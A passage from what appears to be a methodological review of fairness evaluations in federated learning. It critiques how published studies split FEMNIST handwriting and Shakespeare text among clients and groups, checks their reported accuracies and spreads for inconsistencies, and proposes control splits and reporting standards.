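| q-FFL, q = 0 (FedAvg's objective) | 78.8 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| AFL | 77.8 | 71.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| q-FFL, smaller q | 77.8 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| q-FFL, larger q | 77.1 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

Here the formula has only one term, so the shirt client's accuracy is the model's accuracy on shirts. The table therefore shows per-class accuracy, which can be computed for any classifier. From the top row to the bottom row, accuracy rises 8.7 points on shirts and falls 6.6 on pullovers and 7.2 on T-shirts. The three garments look alike in small grey images, so the model probably answers "shirt" more often and mislabels more pullovers and T-shirts.

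The test does check that the methods help the class with the highest loss, as their objectives are designed to do. It is weak evidence about which method does this better. AFL's shirt accuracy varied by 4.2 points between runs, so its average over five runs is uncertain by about 1.9 points, and q-FFL's lead of 3.3 points is less than twice that.

We also learn little about fairness from splitting data by label. A client whose examples are all shirts has no use for the shared model, since its right answer is always "shirt". It is not harmed by poor accuracy in the way that people with an unusual accent are harmed by a speech recogniser that works badly for them.

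### Ten letters, five per client

Yue and colleagues' FEMNIST-skewed test is less extreme. They take the lower-case letters a to j from EMNIST, a public set of handwritten characters, and create 100 clients with five letters each. Each client has 500 images, with 350 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. The table gives the results, averaged over five runs, for the methods that train one shared model.

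| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.2 | 22.3 |
| q-FFL | 84.6 | 18.5 |
| TERM | 84.2 | 13.8 |
| FedMGDA+ | 85.0 | 14.9 |
| GIFAIR-FL | 87.9 | 5.7 |

Among the personalised methods, Ditto reached a mean of 92.5% with a spread of 14.3, and GIFAIR-FL-Per reached 93.0% with a spread of 6.2.

GIFAIR-FL's lead is large on both measures. But every fair method also had higher mean accuracy than FedAvg, by 5 to 9 points, even though shifting weight towards poorly served clients usually lowers the mean. All clients hold 500 images, so FedAvg already weights them equally, and differences in client size cannot explain the accuracy gap. FedAvg may have been unstable or not fully trained, since each client pulls the model towards its own five letters. If so, a longer run or a separately tuned learning rate might close some of the gap. Yue and colleagues used the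 same initial learning rate and decay for every method.

The spreads are also too large for the split as described. If each client's five letters are random and equally common, its accuracy is the average of five of the ten letter accuracies, and the standard deviation of such averages is one third of the standard deviation of the letter accuracies. Ten accuracies that average 79.2% can have a standard deviation of at most 40.6 points, which would require the model to read most letters perfectly and the rest never. FedAvg's spread should therefore be at most 13.5 points, or about 14 allowing for chance in the draw of test images, but it is 22.3. For q-FFL the limit is about 12 and the reported spread is 18.5.

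Something else must have made these clients differ. Unequal amounts of the five letters on each client would be enough, since a client with mostly one letter has an accuracy close to the model's accuracy on that letter. The description gives the number of letters and images per client but not the mix, which could affect the result a lot. A published table of the number of images per class on each client would settle such questions.

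### Why the split flatters personalised models

Personalised models benefit here from having only five letters to tell apart. If the shared model often mistakes i for j, a client that has i but not j can remove all those errors by never predicting j. If letters are assigned at random, this applies to five in nine of the clients that hold i. It improves their accuracy without their models learning anything about how their own users write.

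Comparing two ways of splitting the data gives a rough idea of the size of this bonus. On FEMNIST-skewed, Ditto's mean accuracy is 13.3 points above FedAvg's. When Yue and colleagues instead split the data among 500 clients by writer, as the dataset's creators had, the lead was 3.3 points. The two tests also differ in other ways, including the number of classes, so the split may not account for the whole ten-point difference. The smaller lead is still a reason not to treat 92.5% as the accuracy personalisation would give real users.

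An evaluator can measure how much Ditto gains from learning which letters each client holds by testing FedAvg a second time, with its answers restricted to those letters. Any lead Ditto keeps over the restricted model comes from something else. Learning which characters a client uses is useful in some applications, because a person who never types in Greek should not get Greek suggestions. But users' habits change, and a model that has learned never to answer "j" will misread that letter when its owner writes it.

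### Turning up the skew

These splits are useful mainly because the researcher can change only α while keeping the data, the model and the number of clients the same. Chen and colleagues study clients that send corrupt updates, but they also ran plain averaging without such clients. On CIFAR-10, their shared model's accuracy was 80.2% at α = 10, 78.8% at α = 1 and 65.6% at α = 0.1, so nearly all the drop came below α = 1. It occurred even though the server averaged the clients' models twice as often at α = 0.1, every 49 training steps instead of every 98, with the same total number of steps.

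How much α affects accuracy depends on the dataset. When Maddock and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 0.8 with a small network, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 55.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 93.6% to 96.5% on handwritten digits and from 23.1% to 24.7% on CIFAR-100.

With one draw per class, α also changes how much data each client has. For 100 clients and ten equally large classes, the standard deviation of client size is 95% of the average size when α is 0.1 and 35% when α is 0.8. Using one draw per client and keeping client sizes equal isolates the effect of label skew. On a dataset with 200 classes, Maddock and colleagues found that very small values of α caused sampling problems, so they kept α at 0.3 or above.

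These figures are overall accuracies. A fairness evaluation measures how α changes the differences between clients, and the way researchers score clients can by itself determine the result.

### Large pretrained models and the worst client

Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, ask whether a pretrained language model helps or harms the worst-served client. They used a Dirichlet split to divide 120,000 AG News articles on four topics among ten clients. They compared TextCNN, a small network trained from scratch, with DistilBERT, a pretrained model 25 times as large. The clients adapted DistilBERT with LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

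| α | TextCNN: average | TextCNN: worst client | DistilBERT: average | DistilBERT: worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 | 80.8 | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| 1.0 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| 5.0 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

Naseer and Shoaib conclude that pretrained models worsen the worst client's position under extreme skew and improve it under moderate skew, with a threshold near α = 0.5. But much of this pattern follows from the scoring.

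Each client's score comes from the part of the shared test set that covers the topics it holds. Clients that hold all four topics are therefore tested on the same data, so a single shared model gets the same score for each of them. DistilBERT's gaps of zero at α = 1 and α = 5 follow from this scoring method, which gives any shared model a gap of zero when every client holds every topic.

Missing topics also explain the threshold, since the gap between clients collapses at the point where clients stop missing topics. Client sizes range from 118 to 34,742 articles at α = 0.1, so the split probably used one draw per class. If so, the expected number of empty client-topic combinations, out of 40, is about 14 at α = 0.1, about 0.5 at α = 0.5, and practically zero at α = 1.

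TextCNN's results do not fit this explanation. It used the same splits, so its gaps at α = 1 and α = 5 should also be zero, but they are 5.6 and 3.1 points. Perhaps the researchers scored TextCNN's clients differently, for example with each client's locally trained copy of the model. If so, the two halves of the table are not comparable.

The result at α = 0.1 is also fragile. Naseer and Shoaib give TextCNN's worst-client accuracy as 54.5% in one place and about 32% in another, and the lower figure nearly matches DistilBERT's. They used a single random seed, so the comparison rests on one random split of the data. TextCNN's clients went through their data five times per round, while DistilBERT's went through theirs once. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets, the order reversed at α = 0.1, with a worst-client accuracy of 18.6% for DistilBERT and 0% for TextCNN.

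A client's score depends on which topics it has, not how many articles, so the worst client is the one whose topics the shared model classifies worst. Naseer and Shoaib instead trace DistilBERT's failure to the client with 118 articles, which the largest client outweighs 295 to 1. When they gave small clients more weight in averaging the add-on matrices, worst-client accuracy after 20 rounds fell from 20.5% to 19.6% with a mild correction and to 17.4% with a stronger one. This result fits the explanation based on topics.

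Their advice to report the worst client's accuracy alongside the average is still sound. By the fifth round of the DistilBERT run at α = 0.1, average accuracy had passed 75%, while the worst client's accuracy was 2%.

### Simulating clients without labels

Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (*Federated Dataset Simulation*, 2026) object that a Dirichlet label split captures only one of the many ways real clients differ. It also cannot handle tasks where an example has no single label, such as outlining every object in a street scene. They propose two splits that use the images themselves.

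The geometric split runs every image through a pretrained vision model, which turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. A clustering algorithm then groups the images into as many clusters as there are clients, and each client gets one cluster.

The semantic split uses criteria that people can read, such as cuisine and texture for photographs of food. For each criterion, one model describes every image, and a language model groups the descriptions into a few categories. Each client then gets a random preference for every category, again from a Dirichlet distribution. An image goes to a client with a probability proportional to the product of the client's preferences for that image's categories. For example, if client A's preferences are 0.8 for Italian and 0.5 for crisp, and client B's are 0.1 and 0.6, the products are 0.40 and 0.06, so a picture of a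 crisp pizza goes to A with a probability of 87%.

Siomos and colleagues measured how much the clients differed under each split. The table gives their figures for ten clients and Food101, a set of food photographs, with higher numbers meaning larger differences. The second column shows differences in class proportions, and the third shows differences in the images' visual features, as measured by a separate network.

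| Split | Difference in classes | Difference in image features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.003 | 5.4 |
| Dirichlet label split, α = 0.1 | 0.587 | 24.6 |
| Semantic split, α = 0.1 | 0.284 | 25.3 |
| Geometric split | 0.660 | 127 |

The geometric split uses no labels, yet it separates the classes more sharply than the label split, presumably because pictures of the same dish look alike and land in the same cluster. A fairness test on it would therefore still favour personalised models. The semantic split looks more useful for testing fairness, because it produces about the same difference in image features as the label split with half the difference in classes. Under both the geometric and semantic splits, the same dish can look different from client to client, so a client's accuracy no longer follows from its mix of classes.

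The semantic and geometric splits both work on data that cannot be split by label. On ADE20K, a dataset for labelling every part of a scene, the difference in image features between ten clients was 21.8 for a random split, 92.6 for the semantic split at α = 0.1 and 191 for the geometric split.

Siomos and colleagues want splits that make training harder. They argue that clients that differ only in something irrelevant to the task, such as added noise or rotation, rarely cause difficulty, so the split should follow features that carry information about the label. This is a sensible way to stress-test training methods, but it is less suited to testing fairness because the researcher chooses differences between clients for their difficulty, not for their resemblance to differences between people. For example, a client given a cluster of brown, crisp-looking dishes does not represent any particular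 phone owner's photos.

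## Splitting handwriting by writer and by groups of writers

A natural split divides data by who produced it, which avoids artificial clients. Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) released the best-known natural split for handwriting, Federated Extended MNIST (FEMNIST), in *LEAF*. It contains 805,263 images of single characters by 3,550 writers, in 62 classes (ten digits, 26 capital letters and 26 lowercase letters). Each writer is a client and has 227 images on average, with a standard deviation of 89.

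The images come from a database of NIST, the US standards institute, which collected forms from 3,600 writers. The forms had separate fields for digits, capitals, lowercase letters and free text, so a typical writer produced some of each.

### What a writer split varies

In a label split, the model has one accuracy a_c for each class c, but in a writer split that accuracy also depends on the writer. Client k's score becomes

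A_k = π_k1 a_k1 + π_k2 a_k2 + … + π_kM a_kM

where a_kc is the model's accuracy on class c as client k writes it, and π_kc is still the share of class c in the client's test data. Suppose two writers each have 200 images, including 20 sevens, and one of them puts a bar through the seven. If the model reads 19 of the plain sevens and 12 of the barred ones, and does equally well on everything else, the two writers' accuracies differ by 3.5 points although their labels are the same. No label split can produce that difference.

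*Personalized Federated Learning with Server-Side Information* (2022) attributes the differences between FEMNIST's clients to each person's writing style. There is some evidence that adapting to a writer helps. Caldas and colleagues reported 74.7% accuracy with FedAvg and 80.2% with Reptile, which trains a starting model that each client can adapt in a few steps.

Writers also differ in how many images they have and, to some extent, in their mix of characters. To estimate how much of the spread in accuracy comes from the mix, an evaluator can compute the model's accuracy on each character class over all writers, then use those figures and each writer's mix to predict that writer's accuracy. The remaining spread comes from handwriting or chance.

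### Who the writers were

*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) used NIST's documentation to divide the 3,400 clients in Google's TensorFlow Federated copy of the dataset into 2,900 US Census Bureau staff and 500 students from a high school. On average, each student has about 138 training images and each census writer about 206.

The split between students and census writers is a real group attribute, since it describes the people and existed before anyone planned a fairness test. FedAvg was less accurate on the students, which the paper attributes to there being fewer student clients and examples. A model trained only on the students was more accurate on them than the model trained on everyone, even though it used about a tenth of the images. The student-only model scored 88.2% on students and 75.1% on census writers. The students' handwriting was therefore legible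 enough for the shared model to have done better on them.

Students and census staff differ in age, occupation and probably the conditions under which they filled in the form, and the data cannot separate the effects of these differences. The result offers little, if any, evidence about gender, ethnicity or income, the attributes that usually motivate group fairness.

The two sources can also bias a test whose designer never thought about groups. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) shuffled the 3,400 clients before setting 900 aside for evaluation, because the original order led to very different performance on the two parts, probably because it keeps the students together. In the same experiments, training two shared models and letting each client use the better one raised accuracy by at least 4.3% over FedAvg. Two populations of writers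 would explain that gain, but other differences between clients could too.

### GIFAIR-FL on 500 writers

Yue and colleagues sampled 500 of the 3,550 writers and left each writer's images as they were. They call this test FEMNIST-original. The table gives their results, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Type of model | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Shared | 80.4 | 11.1 |
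| q-FFL | Shared | 80.9 | 10.6 |
| TERM | Shared | 81.0 | 10.3 |
| AFL | Shared | 82.4 | 9.9 |
| GIFAIR-FL | Shared | 83.2 | 5.2 |
| Ditto | Personalised | 83.7 | 10.1 |
| GIFAIR-FL-Per | Personalised | 84.1 | 4.5 |

All the means lie within four points of each other. The spread is near 5 points for both versions of GIFAIR-FL and near 10 for everything else. Each writer has only about 45 test images, so part of every spread is due to chance.

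GIFAIR-FL's lead is hard to reconcile with how little the method can change client weights on these data. The smallest client caps the penalty λ, and when each of the 500 clients is its own group, no client's weight can rise or fall by more than the smallest client's weight. If the smallest writer in the sample has 50 images, the worst-served writer can count as if they had at most 50 extra images, a 22% increase for an average writer. GIFAIR-FL still more than halved the spread, while AFL, which can move nearly all the weight to the worst-served clients, reduced it by only 1.2 points.

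There may be a good explanation, perhaps in how the weights interact with sampling ten clients per round. But the result needs an independent rerun that records the weights before anyone relies on it.

### Three groups by alphabet

For client-group fairness, Yue and colleagues built a second test, FEMNIST-3-groups, by dividing the data as follows. The last two columns, which are not in their table, show what each of two readings of the image count would imply.

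| Group | Classes | Clients | Images, as printed | Images per client if the count is a group total | Share of all images if the count is per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals and digits | 36 | 60 | 800 | 13 | 28% |
| Lowercase and digits | 36 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 58% |
| Capitals, lowercase and digits | 62 | 40 | 600 | 15 | 14% |

Yue and colleagues do not say whether the counts are per client or per group. If they are per group, the whole experiment has 2,400 images. Each client would train on seven to ten images and test on two or three, and all clients together would have 1,680 training images for 62 classes. An accuracy of 80% to 90% is very unlikely with so little data, so the counts are almost certainly per client. Yue and colleagues also give a per-client count, 500 images, for their label-skewed experiment.

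The clients in FEMNIST-3-groups cannot be individual writers. A client with 1,000 images has more than eight standard deviations above the average number per writer, even though these images include only digits and lowercase letters. Yue and colleagues must have pooled the work of at least four or five people for each such client, and probably more. If they drew the images without regard to the writer, every client has a mixture of handwriting and the same letter looks alike across clients, so the dataset is split by label, despite its name.

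The table gives each group's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. TERM-Group applies TERM to the losses of groups instead of clients.

| Method | Capitals | Lowercase | Mixed | Discrepancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.72 | 90.93 | 80.21 | 11.21 |
| q-FFL | 81.15 | 88.24 | 80.93 | 7.31 |
| TERM | 81.29 | 88.08 | 81.84 | 6.79 |
| TERM-Group | 82.01 | 89.13 | 81.75 | 7.38 |
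| FedMGDA+ | 81.03 | 89.12 | 81.33 | 8.09 |
| GIFAIR-FL | 83.41 | 88.29 | 84.37 | 4.88 |
| Ditto (personalised) | 82.37 | 92.05 | 83.03 | 9.68 |
| GIFAIR-FL-Per (personalised) | 83.96 | 91.05 | 84.98 | 7.09 |

Two of these discrepancies differ from the published ones. For Ditto, Yue and colleagues report 9.02, which is the lowercase score minus the mixed score, although the capitals group scored lowest. For GIFAIR-FL, they report 6.07, which matches no pair of groups. An earlier version of the paper gives 3.92, which again comes from subtracting the wrong group's score. GIFAIR-FL has the smallest discrepancy whichever figure is right, so the errors do not change the ranking.

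### Did the best-served group lose?

Yue and colleagues write that "this boost did not affect the performance of other groups", which is true of GIFAIR-FL-Per but not of the shared model. GIFAIR-FL-Per left the lowercase group 0.1 points above its FedAvg score, while under the shared model the group's score fell 2.6 points, from 90.93% to 88.29%.

The loss is probably not due to chance. If the reported variation is the standard deviation between runs, the loss is 2.2 times its standard error and the mixed group's gain of 4.2 points is 2.7 times its standard error, so the evidence for the loss is nearly as strong as the evidence for the gain.

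Still, GIFAIR-FL balanced gains and losses better than the other shared-model methods. Under q-FFL, the lowercase group lost 2.7 points, about the same as under GIFAIR-FL, but the capitals group gained only 1.4 points and the mixed group 0.7, compared with 3.7 and 4.2 under GIFAIR-FL.

How much GIFAIR-FL raises average accuracy over FedAvg depends on the weighting. The gain is 1.7 points if each group counts equally, 0.6 points if each client does, and under 0.1 points if each image does. The lowercase group has half of the clients and more than half of the images, so its loss offsets most or all of the other groups' gains.

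The paper's appendix plots accuracy against λ for this test but omits the mixed group "for the sake of neatness". Yue and colleagues expect the mixed group's line to run between the other two. But this group scored lowest under q-FFL and TERM-Group, and its line would be the most useful to readers because it is the smallest group and has the most classes.

### What the groups stand for

Yue and colleagues write that they chose the groups because most people prefer lowercase letters and a few prefer capitals or a mixture. They cite a study by Jones and Mewhort, but it counts letters in large collections of English text and does not measure how many people write in capitals. FEMNIST's writers do not divide this way either, since the form they filled in required both cases.

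The groups therefore represent alphabets, but they also differ in other ways. The lowercase group has the most clients, the most images per client and only 36 classes, while the mixed group has the fewest clients, the fewest images and all 62 classes. Any of these differences could explain why the lowercase group scores 11 points higher under FedAvg.

The capitals group has the same number of classes as the lowercase group but scores as low as the mixed one, possibly because many capitals look just like their lowercase forms, especially when scaled to the same size. EMNIST, the source of the images, also has a 47-class version that merges the upper and lower case of 15 letters, including C, O and S.

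If the classes within each group are equally common, the 200 clients hold about 3,200 images of a lowercase c and 1,700 of a capital C. Under FedAvg, a shared model that cannot tell them apart does best by predicting "c" for both, which is right for the lowercase group and wrong for the capitals group. Giving more weight to the capitals group shifts predictions towards "C", so one group gains roughly what the other loses. In a real application the error might not matter, because a form reader that returns "c" for "C" has still identified the letter.

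Ditto's results suggest this is only part of the explanation. Personalisation should remove most of these errors on clients that hold no lowercase letters, but Ditto raised the capitals group's score by only 2.7 points, leaving it 9.7 points behind the lowercase group. Either Ditto kept the personal models too close to the shared one, or the capitals group has another disadvantage, such as less training data.

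### Control splits

Running the same methods on a few altered splits would separate these causes. Each row of the table changes one thing about FEMNIST-3-groups.

| Altered split | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Give every group all 62 classes, with the numbers of clients and images as before | Any gap that remains comes from group size |
| Keep the alphabets, but give every group 60 clients with 800 images each | Any gap that remains comes from the alphabets |
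| Swap the sizes of the capitals and lowercase groups | If the lowercase group still leads, capitals are harder for the model even with more data |
| Keep the split, but count the two cases of look-alike letters as one class when scoring | If the gap shrinks, part of it came from guessing the case |
| Give every client the same mix and number of images, and form three groups at random | The discrepancy shows how large a gap chance produces |

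Size or alphabet alone may not explain the results of the second and third splits, because a harder alphabet may need more data. In that case, the evaluator should run all four combinations of alphabet and size for the capitals and lowercase groups.

Comparing the students with the census writers would be a better test still. Each client could be one person, and the group would describe that person instead of a choice made by the experimenter. The evaluator can draw 500 census writers with the same image counts as the 500 students. Any remaining gap between the groups cannot then be due to unequal numbers of clients or images.

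### Several datasets share the name

Two papers that report results "on FEMNIST" may have used different data. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *FairEquityFL*, proposed a way of choosing clients so that all of them take part in training. They describe FEMNIST as the federated version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and split the images by sorted shards. This discards the grouping by writer, which is the dataset's main purpose. *CatFedAvg* (2020) uses the name FEMNIST for a 47-class dataset that it divided among clients itself.

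FedAvg's accuracy on "FEMNIST" is 57.7% in Islam and colleagues' experiments, 74.7% in those of Caldas and colleagues and 80.4% in Yue and colleagues' 500-writer test. The split is only one reason for these differences, because the models and the length of training also differed. Comparing a new method's score with a FedAvg score from another paper is therefore unreliable.

Versions that split by writer also differ. The TensorFlow Federated copy has 3,400 writers, while Caldas and colleagues have 3,550. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) uses the TensorFlow copy both with 62 classes and with only the ten digits. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) drops every writer with fewer than 100 images. Small test sets do give unreliable scores, but FedAvg gives these writers the least weight, so leaving them out may make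 the model look fairer than it is.

*Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (2021) uses "EMNIST" for images split by a Dirichlet draw and "FEMNIST" for images split by writer, a convention worth copying. It reports training on a 15% subsample of FEMNIST.

### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret or repeat a handwriting test:

- The source of the images (Caldas and colleagues' files, the TensorFlow Federated copy or the original EMNIST) and the number of classes.
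- The rule that assigns images to clients, and whether each client is one person.
- Which writers the experimenters left out, how they sampled the rest, and whether every method and every run used the same writers.
- The number of images per client, with its mean, standard deviation and minimum, and the number of test images.
- For each group, the clients, the classes, the images per client and the reason for forming the group.
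- The accuracy of every group under every method, including FedAvg, so that losses are visible.
- Whether each client or each image counts equally in the average. Caldas and colleagues recommend stating this, and they also report accuracy at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of clients.

For a test like the one on 500 writers, a short description of the data could read: "We used FEMNIST from LEAF, which has 62 classes, and treated each writer as one client. We drew 500 of the 3,550 writers at random and used the same 500 for every method. Writers had 227 images on average, 45 of them for testing, and all writers counted equally."

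## Splitting Shakespeare's text by speaker and by the speaker's gender

The best-known natural split for text comes from Shakespeare's plays. McMahan and colleagues made each speaking role in each play a client. The version in LEAF, the collection from Caldas and colleagues that also contains FEMNIST, has 1,129 roles.

The model reads 80 characters (letters, spaces and punctuation marks) from a role's lines and predicts the next one, a task similar to a phone keyboard's text prediction. Accuracy is the share of characters it predicts correctly.

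A sample is a window of 80 characters plus the character that follows. LEAF has 4,226,158 samples, with a mean of 3,743 per role and a standard deviation of 6,212, which implies that most roles are small and a few are very large. Li and colleagues drew 31 roles with a mean of 3,749 samples and a standard deviation of 6,912. Because FedAvg weights each role by its number of samples, the effective number of roles in this subset is about seven.

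Roles probably differ mainly in how much text they have. The labels are text characters, which any long English text uses in roughly the same proportions, so they are not skewed like the labels of a client that holds only shirts. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated datasets, nevertheless describes each role's text as having highly skewed labels, as well as being narrow in style and topic. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 41 rounds to reach 54% accuracy on the split by role and 192 on an even, random split, a difference they attribute largely to the long roles.

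### Cutting a role into training and test text

McMahan et al. train on the first 80% of each role's lines and test on the rest. The test text comes from later in the play, with new events and sometimes new names, much as a keyboard model trained on last month's messages is used on this month's. Li et al. and Yue et al. split each role's data at random instead, which can put one piece of a speech in the training set and the next in the test set.

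The windows also overlap. LEAF has nearly as many samples as there are characters in McMahan and colleagues' text (4.43 million), so a new window must start at almost every character. With five-character windows, "tomorrow" would give "tomor" followed by r, "omorr" followed by o, and "morro" followed by w. If an evaluator randomly assigns 80-character windows to training and test sets, the character to be predicted for a test window also appears in the next 80 windows, and about 56 of those go into a 70% training set.

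How much this helps the model depends on what it learns to predict. McMahan and colleagues' network predicts the next character at every position in a window, so with overlapping windows it would train directly on the test answers. A network that predicts only the character after each window gets indirect help at most. An evaluator can avoid the problem by splitting each role's text in order into training and test parts, with a gap of 80 characters between them.

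Software copies of the dataset add further choices. TensorFlow's copy has 715 roles, and each example is a run of consecutive lines. *PyTorch version of LEAF*, a documentation page for the federated learning library FedLab, lists options that include a minimum number of samples per role. Raising the minimum carries the same risk as dropping writers with few images. Another option splits the data by role, so that some roles never take part in training. *FedOAED* (2025) does this with 904 roles for training and 225 for evaluation, so its scores measure how well a model performs on roles left out of training.

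### Individual fairness on 31 roles

Li and colleagues compared FedAvg's objective with q-FFL on their 31 roles, using five random splits of the text. The table shows accuracy in per cent and how much it varied between splits.

| Measure | FedAvg (q = 0) | q-FFL (q = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy, each sample counted equally | 51.1 ± 0.3 | 52.1 ± 0.3 |
| Worst tenth of roles, test | 39.7 ± 2.8 | 42.1 ± 2.1 |
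| Best tenth of roles, test | 72.9 ± 6.7 | 69.0 ± 4.4 |
| Variance of test accuracy across roles | 82 ± 41 | 54 ± 27 |
| Average training accuracy | 72.7 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 1.2 |

The variance fell by a third, but it varied so much between splits that the drop is only about 1.3 times its standard error, if the two columns are treated as independent. The rows for a tenth of the 31 roles cover only about three roles each, so they are uncertain too. The one-point rise in average accuracy is the only clear change in test results.

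It is also doubtful that the extra weight q-FFL gives to roles with high loss caused any of this. At q = 0.001, the smallest value Li and colleagues tried, doubling a role's loss raises its weight by only 0.07%. However, their solver also takes smaller steps when clients send large updates, which may have limited overfitting. That would explain why training accuracy fell by six points while test accuracy rose.

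Yue and colleagues also used 31 roles. Their averages count each role equally.

| Method | Type of model | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Shared | 53.21 | 9.25 |
| q-FFL | Shared | 53.90 | 7.52 |
| AFL | Shared | 54.58 | 8.44 |
| GIFAIR-FL | Shared | 57.04 | 3.14 |
| Ditto | Personalised | 60.74 | 8.32 |
| GIFAIR-FL-Per | Personalised | 61.58 | 4.33 |

GIFAIR-FL's spread was a third of FedAvg's, and its mean was 3.8 points higher. FedAvg's spread varied by 6.17 points between runs, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but the reduction is 2.2 standard errors and is probably not due to chance.

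It is harder to explain how the method did this. As in the test on 500 writers, the smallest client limits every change in weight, and the limit is tighter here because some of Shakespeare's roles are very short. If the smallest of the 31 roles has 200 samples, a role of average length on which the model performs poorly can gain only about 5% in weight.

The means and spreads in *AdaFed* for FedAvg, q-FFL, AFL and Ditto match Yue and colleagues' to the second decimal. Separate training runs would not agree that closely, so *AdaFed* is not a second confirmation of the baseline figures. Its table also gives Ditto a mean of 60.74% but only 55.92% for the best-served tenth of roles, which is impossible if both figures come from the same accuracies.

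A more useful test in *AdaFed* keeps only the 20 roles with more than 10,000 samples each. FedAvg's spread is then 1.24 points and every other method's is between 0.98 and 1.23, so little unevenness is left to remove. The network was smaller and the training shorter, so the comparison with 9.25 is rough. Still, it suggests that short roles produce most of the spread, either because the model performs badly on them or because they have so few test characters that their scores are noisy.

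Those 20 roles hold over 200,000 samples, while Li and colleagues' 31 roles hold 116,214 in total. "31 Shakespeare roles" therefore refers to at least two different datasets.

### Men's roles and women's roles

The Shakespeare data had no gender labels, so for client-group fairness Yue and colleagues looked up the roles' genders on the Folger Shakespeare Library's website and picked 25 male and 10 female roles. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 200 datasets, lists references to people in the text as the data's only sensitive features.

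The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Men | Women | Discrepancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.95 | 40.39 | 32.56 |
| q-FFL | 67.14 | 43.26 | 23.88 |
| FedMGDA+ | 67.07 | 43.85 | 23.22 |
| GIFAIR-FL | 67.42 | 52.04 | 15.38 |
| Ditto (personalised) | 74.19 | 45.73 | 28.46 |
| GIFAIR-FL-Per (personalised) | 73.95 | 54.88 | 19.07 |

GIFAIR-FL more than halved FedAvg's discrepancy. The women gained 11.7 points and the men lost 5.5, so Yue and colleagues' remark that other groups did not suffer is wrong here too. The men's loss is about six times its standard error, much clearer than the one in the handwriting test. Under q-FFL and FedMGDA+, the men lost slightly more and the women gained less than a third as much, so GIFAIR-FL had the better trade-off.

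How much the average falls depends on the weighting. With every role counted equally, it falls from 63.7% to 63.0%. Yue and colleagues do not give the men's share of the text, but if it is 90% and every character of text counts equally, the average falls from 69.7% to 65.9%.

In this test, the weights can plausibly explain the result. With two groups, GIFAIR-FL can at most double the women's total weight, a much larger change than it can make for a single role among 31.

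The test cannot show whether the gap has anything to do with gender. Yue and colleagues note that the men's roles have more text, and there are also two and a half times as many of them. If a man's role is twice as long as a woman's on average, the men's roles supply 83% of the training text, and FedAvg would favour them even if Shakespeare had written men and women in the same way. Ditto's results fit this explanation, because adapting a model to a role requires text from that role, and personalisation left the women 28 points behind.

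### Two FedAvg averages that disagree

The 63.7% average over the 35 roles is odd because FedAvg scored 53.2% on 31 roles in the same paper with the same training settings.

A different choice of roles could explain some of the difference, but the 25 men would have to be unusually predictable, since their average matches the best three of Li and colleagues' 31 roles. Choosing long roles would not be enough, as the 20 long roles in *AdaFed* averaged only 50.5%. Weighting is not a promising explanation either, because Li and colleagues weight samples equally and Yue and colleagues weight roles equally, yet their FedAvg averages on 31 roles are only two points apart.

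The scores may come from different text. The men's 72.95% is very close to the 72.7% that Li and colleagues report for FedAvg on training text, so perhaps the scoring included some training text. This would not explain the women's 40.4%, which is below even the 46.4% for the worst tenth of roles on training text.

A list of the 35 roles, with the number of training and test characters and the accuracy for each, would probably settle the question. Until someone publishes one, the ranking of the methods is more believable than the 33-point gap.

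### Giving every role the same amount of text

An evaluator who wants to know whether gender matters has to remove the differences in text. One design is as follows.

1. Choose a minimum length, say 5,000 characters, and leave out shorter roles.
2. Pair each woman with a man from the same play, so that both groups share its subject and setting.
3. Train on the first 4,000 characters of every role, leave a gap of 80, and test on what follows.
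4. Train FedAvg on equal numbers of men and women, and repeat with different pairs.

If the gap nearly vanishes, the original one came from the number of roles and the amount of text. If a large gap remains, the women's lines are harder for the model to predict for some other reason. The design discards most of the text of the longest roles and leaves out every messenger and servant with a handful of lines, so the result would apply only to substantial parts.

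A companion test uses only men. The evaluator takes 35 men, trims the text of ten of them to match the text lengths of Yue and colleagues' ten women, and trains FedAvg as before. If those ten men also score about 30 points below the other 25, unequal amounts of text are enough to produce the published gap.

### What the roles can stand for

Shakespeare's roles are a reasonable test of how a training method handles very unequal amounts of real text, since no experimenter chose their lengths. Recent papers mostly use them this way. *FedOAED* contrasts their severe imbalance with image datasets that give every client the same amount of data. *FedAdaVR* (2026), which deals with rounds in which few clients take part, uses all 1,129 roles. Maddock and colleagues use the roles to test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

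Shakespeare's characters are a poor substitute for real people. No one is harmed when a model mispredicts a character's next letter. Shakespeare wrote nearly all the lines, so a difference between the male and female roles reflects how he wrote them and can't support a conclusion about women who type on phones. Ten roles are also too few to represent even his female characters.

Caldas and colleagues recommend breaking results down by play. Roles in the same play share names, places and subjects, and their lines respond to one another, so they are not independent clients. If most of the ten women came from comedies and most of the men from histories, part of the gender gap would reflect the difference between the two genres, which a table by play could show. But 35 roles from more than 30 plays is only about one role per play, too few for this breakdown to be useful. The full dataset has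 about 30 roles per play, enough to compare men and women within many of the plays.

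## Scoring each client and summing up the spread

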